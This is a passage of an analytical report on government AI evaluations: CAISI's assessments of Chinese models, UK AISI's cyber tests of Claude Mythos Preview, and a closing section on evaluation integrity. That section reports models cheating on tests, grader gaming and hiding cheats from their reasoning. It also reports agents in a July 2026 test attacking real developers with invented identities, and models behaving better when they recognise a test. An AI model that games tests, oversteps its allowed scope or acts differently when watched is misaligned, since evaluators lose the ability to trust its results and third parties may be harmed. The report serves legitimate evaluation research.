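Outsiders cannot reproduce the PortBench result, and the May report promised a fuller description of the test. The July assessment explained the scoring and gave margins of error: 43.8% ± 5.4 for V4 Pro and 78.0% ± 2.6 for GPT-5.5. If these are standard errors, as in CAISI's charts, the difference between the scores is nearly six times its own standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 5.4-point error also suggests that PortBench contains fewer than about 85 independent tasks. None of this would reveal a faulty task or an unfair scoring rule.

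The rest is easier to check because V4 Pro's weights, the agent program and seven of the nine benchmarks are public. Anyone with enough computing power could run the model on all 285 hacking puzzles and replace CAISI's estimate with a measured score.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object more to the setup than to the secrecy. CAISI's agent gives a model a command line, a loop and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller programs such as Claude Code or OpenCode. They argue that benchmarks with simple setups have wrongly suggested that models cannot yet convert a whole application to another programming language, although developers had recently converted the software tool Bun with a million lines of changes. They would test each model in the program that suits it best, with its own prompts.

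CAISI answers that it controlled the agent software and budgets to make the models comparable. This is a fair way to compare models, but it may not show the best that each can do. Better software would probably raise every model's score, and it would narrow the gap only if it helped V4 Pro more than its rivals. The setup can matter, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. Only a test of V4 Pro and a US rival in both kinds of setup could settle this objection, and neither CAISI nor its critics have published one.

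The same difficulty arises with SWE-bench Verified, on which DeepSeek reported a score of 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent software and token budget, so its result does not refute DeepSeek's figure.

### Independent estimates of the gap

Most other groups that had measured the gap between US and Chinese models found a shorter or steadier lag than CAISI did. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Brand and Lambert put the gap between open and closed models on the same index at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The Decoder contrasted the widening gap in CAISI's chart with an index from the company Artificial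 Analysis, on which the gap between the two countries stayed fairly constant.

CAISI wrote that the US frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months. That is well within Epoch AI's range, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of about seven months. The main disagreement is about whether the gap is growing, and it comes partly from the choice of units. If US models improve faster than they used to, the gap in scores can widen while the lag stays at eight months.

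Converting points into months also exaggerates small differences. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on 18 November. If the lag is the time since a US model first reached a given score, a model released in late April 2026 with a score of 150 would be more than eight months behind, but one with a score of 151 would be about five months behind. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 Pro runs from 147.4 to 152.5, so a one-point difference is too small for the index to measure reliably.

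Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It compared the average gap in points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI had estimated a gap of about the same size between V4 Pro and the US frontier, but described it as eight months.

The later government results do not support a steadily widening gap either. GPT-5.2 was six months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so by CAISI's method the lag had shrunk from eight months to six. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber skills and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. These results cover only a few models, and the British figures cover only cyber skills.

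### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared the cost of using V4 Pro and a US model. It excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

One criticism of the filter is that it removed every US model that matches V4 Pro at a much higher price, so the result doesn't help a customer choose between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6. But the filter made the comparison harder for DeepSeek by leaving in the cheapest serious US competitor, and V4 Pro still came out ahead on most tests. GPT-5.4 mini was also a close match on the full suite, so using public benchmarks in the filter probably did no harm.

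A more serious limitation is that the calculation counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money each spent on failed attempts. CAISI also excluded PortBench, because its cost method could not yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because its run of GPT-5.4 mini had technical problems. A customer's bill is likely to be highest for long programming jobs like those in PortBench.

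### The other Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation in the series covered three DeepSeek models and four US ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that the best US model did best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. A comparable US model cost 35% less on average, but V4 Pro partly reversed that result seven months later.

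The next report, in December, covered Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 in software and cyber tasks. K2 Thinking had the highest score of the seven models on one mathematics test, 93.1% against GPT-5's 91.8%. CAISI also measured how often models' answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. K2 Thinking's did about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

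The GLM-5.2 assessment, published in July 2026, is the clearest example of claim-testing in the series because it quotes the developer, Z.ai, alongside CAISI's findings. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming. It disputed Z.ai's claim that the model's programming ability ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. GLM-5.2 was also 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test.

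Later that month, the US and UK centres jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company published the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills. The model's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can produce working attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. With no successes in 41 attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7% by the 3/*n* rule.

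The joint report scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier had scored it at 21.4%, with an error of 0.9 points, and the joint report does not explain the change. The difference does not affect the ranking, but it is about three times the stated error, so the setup or scoring probably changed.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and NIST lists a publication on it by the US centre. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, the company claimed that the model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on benchmarks of exploitation, the building of working attacks from software flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives Z.ai's ExploitBench figures as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October and also found that exploitation ability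 had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate such gains, so it is useful that another government's testers confirmed this one.

### A US agency judging Chinese companies

The Decoder remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." His department oversees CAISI and promotes US companies, so it has an obvious interest in such a result, as it had a stake in the dispute over AD-X2.

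But CAISI has also published findings that go against that interest, including that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest US competitor and that none of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2. Any bias would more likely come from the choice of tests and conditions than from false scores. In July, for instance, CAISI tested US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on the hacking puzzles that way, which matches the 71% in the V4 Pro report, so CAISI probably switched off the safeguards for that report too. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public version of GPT-5.5 might refuse some of the same tasks.

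The published evaluations concentrate on Chinese models partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish research on them. Chinese models are also easier to write about, because anyone can download an open-weight model and report what it does, whereas US developers give the centre access under voluntary agreements, and the government has restricted what the centre can publish. In NIST's list of publications, every evaluation of a named model since the centre was renamed in June 2025 is of a Chinese model. An earlier entry describes a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute.

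The public can still learn something about US models from these reports, because CAISI uses those models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores on nine benchmarks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, they scored 57.2%, 38.1% and 40.7% respectively. The assessment also compares how often US and Chinese models answered dangerous questions about biology and cyberattacks. But CAISI does not compare the US models' results with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own claims, as it did with Z.ai's.

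## The UK evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 UK AISI published a test of a US developer's claim about its own model. CAISI had published no such test since it was renamed in 2025. The claim was unusual because the developer, Anthropic, said its model was dangerous. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at computer security. UK AISI published its results on 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026).

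### The alarm and the critics

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said that Mythos Preview had, within a few weeks, found thousands of severe flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If such abilities spread to people who would misuse them, the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in their software first.

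The Bank of England and other British bodies began urgent discussions about the risk to banks from Mythos, and the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of major banks, according to *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Critics accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on 9 April, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX.

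LeCun was replying to a post by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort described how AISLE took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found the simpler flaw, and one fully explained the harder one. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model, though he acknowledged that the experiment did not show small models finding and attacking such flaws unaided.

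In a follow-up that weakened the result, AISLE ran six of the models three times each on a repaired version of the simpler code. Only one model correctly called it safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. By Mayo's standard, a detection is poor evidence of skill if the model would have reported a flaw whether or not one existed. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, another security company, Semgrep, pointed older models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to the right files without hints, and none found either flaw.

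### What would have refuted either side

Anthropic's announcement made several claims that need different tests. A few real examples are enough to show that the model can find serious flaws, and Anthropic described some that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from the details. A hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the company has not changed its findings since April.

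The figure of "thousands" is less certain. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, cites a Tom's Hardware analysis, according to which Anthropic extrapolated it from fewer than 200 manually checked reports. A random sample of nearly 200 would be enough to estimate what share of the reports were genuine, so the criticism is serious only if the checked reports were unrepresentative.

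The claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance would be refuted if older or cheaper models did as well under the same conditions. LeCun's remark is too vague to test, but AISLE's criticism, that available models could already do much of the work, would be weakened if Mythos Preview completed attacks that those models could not. *Threat Inflation*, a sceptical newsletter post, said that a low score on UK AISI's simulated attacks would undermine the claims about hacking.

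The claim that a general release would have been dangerous is much harder to refute, because Anthropic withheld the model and no one could observe what a release would have done.

### UK AISI's access and its two kinds of test

The restriction also kept most independent testers away from the model. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). PoliticsHome described UK AISI's report as the world's only independent assessment of the model's capabilities. The institute has about 100 employees and no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models.

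UK AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. By late March, it had also published results for seven models on its two simulated networks, as its list of posts shows. It therefore could not have designed those networks to make Anthropic's new model look good or bad.

UK AISI tests models on capture-the-flag tasks, as CAISI also does. In each task, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts the tasks into four levels, from ones suited to people with a technical background but little knowledge of security to ones that typically need more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run. No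 model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

The 73% comes from fairly few tasks. By July the whole set had 96, and eight of the 70 that UK AISI uses for historical comparisons were at expert level, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If the set was the same in April, it had at most 34 expert tasks, counting those eight and all 26 outside the comparison group. Running each task five times shows how consistently the model solves it, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others.

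The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

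### Three completions in ten attempts

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

One completion shows that a model can carry out the whole attack, but ten attempts give very little information about how often it will succeed. The exact 95% interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times in ten about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, the model would succeed three times or fewer about as often.

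A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, or roughly $425 a run if it used tokens in the same way. At a 30% success rate, an attacker would spend an average of about $1,400 for each complete attack. Across the 95% interval for the success rate, that average ranges from about $650 to $6,400.

The completions are also weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, which completed none of its ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is better evidence because it includes the failed attempts. But the steps come in sequence, so a single obstacle that stops only one model can produce a large difference. UK AISI's chart shows the range between the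 best and worst runs, which is not enough to calculate a standard error.

Mythos Preview failed on the other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Quinn took this as a sign that the model lacked some of the skills needed for complex networks. UK AISI was more cautious, saying that the failure did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to pass through first. It also noted that scores on its ranges were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens and would probably improve with more tokens.

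### Networks without defenders

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The test therefore could not distinguish a stealthy attacker from a noisy one that a company would have quickly noticed and shut out. It also did not require the model to gain initial access to the network.

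UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network, but said "we cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended ones. It planned to build ranges with active defences, but its ranges still had none in July. During one of its cyber tests that summer, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

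### A stronger version of the model

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges. The intervals below are exact 95% intervals for the success rate.

| Model | Range | Completed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
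| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The rise from three completions to six could easily be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and had nine completions between them, the newer one would get six or more nearly one time in five. The result on Cooling Tower is more informative, because no model had completed that range before.

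Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A reader commenting on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* said that this was the version Anthropic had launched on 7 April, and that UK AISI's first report covered a weaker, earlier one. If so, the April report understated the abilities of the model under debate. LMArena's ranking, by contrast, overstated Llama 4's abilities, because the version it tested was tuned to do well there.

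### How fast hacking skills are doubling

UK AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. UK AISI said it was unclear whether these results marked a faster trend or a single jump.

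The 4.7-month figure ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. The task lengths are less reliable, because UK AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

These tasks cannot show how far the newest models have moved beyond the trend. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though UK AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the ranges. The results therefore give only a minimum estimate of its ability.

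In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that there was a sudden jump. It argues that recent gains follow long-term trends, and points out that researchers in early 2025 predicted the next year's scores on SWE-bench Verified fairly accurately. This is weak evidence about hacking, because SWE-bench Verified tests how well models fix ordinary bugs, and its scores cannot rise above 100% however much the models improve.

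By December AISI had partly filled the gap left by the missing security measures. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a call for action, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). These results are not direct evidence about Mythos Preview, but they support Anthropic's warning in April that other developers would soon have such capabilities.

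### New flaws in real software

UK AISI's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was an advance on earlier models and could link many steps into a complete attack without help. They did not cover Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. They also did not compare the model directly with skilled humans, since the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long a person would need.

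Other testers have filled part of this gap. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's code, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. This supports the part of the claim that Anthropic's researchers emphasise. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine them.

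Results from real projects are mixed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, expected a long list of flaws from Mythos Preview and got one, of low severity. He called the affair "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". AISLE says its own system then found six more. But cURL is small and has been checked unusually thoroughly. The developers of the Firefox browser, a far larger program, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Because the developers had to repair these flaws, their count is better evidence than Anthropic's estimate, but it does not show how many an older model would have found with the same effort.

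The suggestion that no other model matched Mythos Preview has held up less well. Within weeks, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public, equalled the first version's three completions of The Last Ones. XBOW added that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. This weakens Anthropic's case for keeping its model from the public but does not eliminate it, because GPT-5.5 was much worse at building attacks on ExploitBench and its public version has safeguards. Those safeguards are not strong, however. The New York Times reported in May that UK AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

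### Whether the test advertised the model

A high score on a hacking test is a warning to the public and a recommendation to customers who want a model that is good with code. Anthropic was charging its partners for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, and a government had now called the model "a step up" on its rivals. UK AISI gained as well. Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, said the evaluation had drawn interest from other countries, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A high score therefore suited both the developer and the tester. Ritchie also wanted the Bureau of Standards to find that his powder worked, but the Bureau had nothing to gain by agreeing.

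The published reports do not look like advertising, though. UK AISI reported the failure on Cooling Tower and the lack of defenders in its first account. It then put GPT-5.5 through the same simulation and published a result that matched Mythos Preview's. Testing rivals in the same way is probably the best answer to the objection, because an endorsement is less valuable when it isn't exclusive. The institute has also dealt with one personal conflict of interest. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

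UK AISI's dependence on developers for access is a more serious problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the institute access, although comparable US organisations got it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch. Anthropic has not explained why, and some observers suspected political motives more than fear of a bad result. The British government pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex objected that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and argued that governments should make independent safety testing compulsory.

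## Models that cheat on tests or recognise them

Secret tasks stop developers from training on the answers, but testers who have them and access to the model can still get a misleading result. The model may look more capable than it is by earning its score without doing the task. It may also look safer than it is by recognising the test and behaving better than it would elsewhere.

### Cheating in UK AISI's hacking tests

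UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measures how often models try to cheat. It defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which require hacking, so the difference between a clever solution and a cheat depends on the limits the testers set.

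UK AISI used another AI model to read the record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and flag any attempt to cheat. All five tested models tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If each model had about 475 independent runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is about three times its standard error, but the gaps between adjacent rates could easily be due to chance. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the testing software for the answer.

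More capable models did not cheat more often in this study, and AISI thinks that training methods explain much of the variation. An earlier study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which CAISI's *Background* describes, found that more capable models generally cheated more. But those researchers had made the tasks impossible to pass without cheating. Five models from two companies are also too few to show a trend.

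The British figures count attempts to cheat, most of which may not have affected a score. UK AISI's staff manually review transcripts before the institute publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheat has inflated a published score. It cannot rule out cheats that its reviewers missed.

When asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning did not always reveal it either. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it wrote none for the offending action in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. UK AISI could not do this analysis for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

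Reviewers therefore have to recognise many cheats from the actions alone. UK AISI estimated how many its AI monitor missed by testing it on cheats that people had already identified. That sample would include few cheats that are hard for people to spot, and the monitor probably does worse on those, so UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

### What cheating does to a score

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reported a search of CAISI's old transcripts for cheats that had succeeded. The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer during the test. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

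| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Produced the required effect without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

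The highest rate of cheating was on CVE-Bench, a private CAISI benchmark that included some of CAISI's own tasks. In each task, a model must attack a server through a particular software flaw. The scoring program checked whether the attack had the required effect but not how the model achieved it, so keeping the tasks secret could not have prevented this kind of cheating.

The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI found five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, all by OpenAI's o4-mini. These cases raised the model's score across 498 tasks by about one percentage point, which could change the ranking of two models with similar scores. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly.

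Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that 12 of those passes were illegitimate. Counting the 12 as failures gives a corrected score of 48%. Leaving those tasks out gives 48 out of 88, or 54.5%. The first method may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to pass some of the 12 without cheating. Testers can find out by closing the loophole and running those tasks again, which would give a score between 48% and 60%.

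If the reviewers caught only half of the cheating, 24 passes were illegitimate and the score should be 36%, 12 points below the published 48%. If reviewers detect a share *d* of illegitimate passes and make no false accusations, the number of honest passes is total passes − (detected cheats / *d*), which here is 60 − 12/0.5 = 36. A rival that honestly passed 45 tasks would wrongly rank below this model. Using more tasks would reduce the standard error, which is about 5 points here, but not the error from undetected cheating.

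### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 runs of a UK AISI test went beyond cheating and took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared two simulated networks over 122 runs by seven models. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

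In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents had not escaped from a sealed environment.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took the actions in nine of its 43 runs. This 21% rate is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, since agents behaved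 the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and that it was able to resume most of them. The institute also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It asked METR for an independent review and agreed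 to share the transcripts.

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this belief explained its actions. The UK AISI researchers replayed the run with simulated responses and no internet connection. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

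After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such instructions normally come from the user or the system, so the model may have given less weight to a line in its own summary. Even so, the replay is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding. It also shows why testers should not rely on a model's answers about how it would behave.

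### Recognising a test

Newer models behaved better in the replay, and Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack at all. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model would act as its developers intended. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from models recognising tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

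In 96% of cases in one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A rate that high could make a clean safety result much less informative. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. By the 3/*n* rule, this supports a failure rate below 1%. But if in 96% of those runs the model considered that it might be under test, only 12 remain in which it apparently did not. Twelve clean runs support only a failure rate below about 22%. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

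The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently, however, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for a connection between awareness and actions. In 43% of the transcripts in its automated audit, it found signs that awareness had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

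To measure the effect, testers must give the model the same tasks many times and change only whether it believes it is being tested. peralice (2026) tried a simple version of this in another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In one task designed to tempt models to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

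This is evidence that Fable 5.2's behaviour depended on the sentence, but the experiment covered only one obvious trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The sentence may also have acted as a hint to behave well, besides making the model more certain that it was being tested. A better experiment would also try a sentence that encourages good conduct without mentioning a benchmark. The model also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so a low cheating rate on obvious traps may not carry over to normal work.

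Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when the safety organisation Apollo Research removed a model's awareness of the test, and decreased when it added awareness. Tests that the models Apollo studied recognised would therefore have made them look safer than they were.

Bad behaviour is still important evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated too, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss an attack just because the model had called its surroundings a simulation. This weakens the argument a developer might make that its model attacked only because it knew the targets were not real.

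### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to stop models from finding answers online is to disconnect them. CAISI decided to run coding tests fully offline and to let models in cyber tests install software but visit only approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. But real attackers can use the whole internet, so a restricted cyber test may understate what a model could help them do.

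CAISI also rewrote its rules, an earlier version of which had banned looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code to study it. The new rules allow such research and state that the model will fail if it produces the required effect without using the specified flaw. Testers need to enforce such rules, or models that obey them will be at a disadvantage.

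CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it checks large numbers of transcripts. Several AI reviewers look for cheating, and CAISI averages their confidence scores. People checked every successful cheat that CAISI reported. The AI reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Publishing transcripts would let outsiders look for cheats, but it would reveal private tasks. CAISI's compromise is to share transcripts for a representative subset of tasks.

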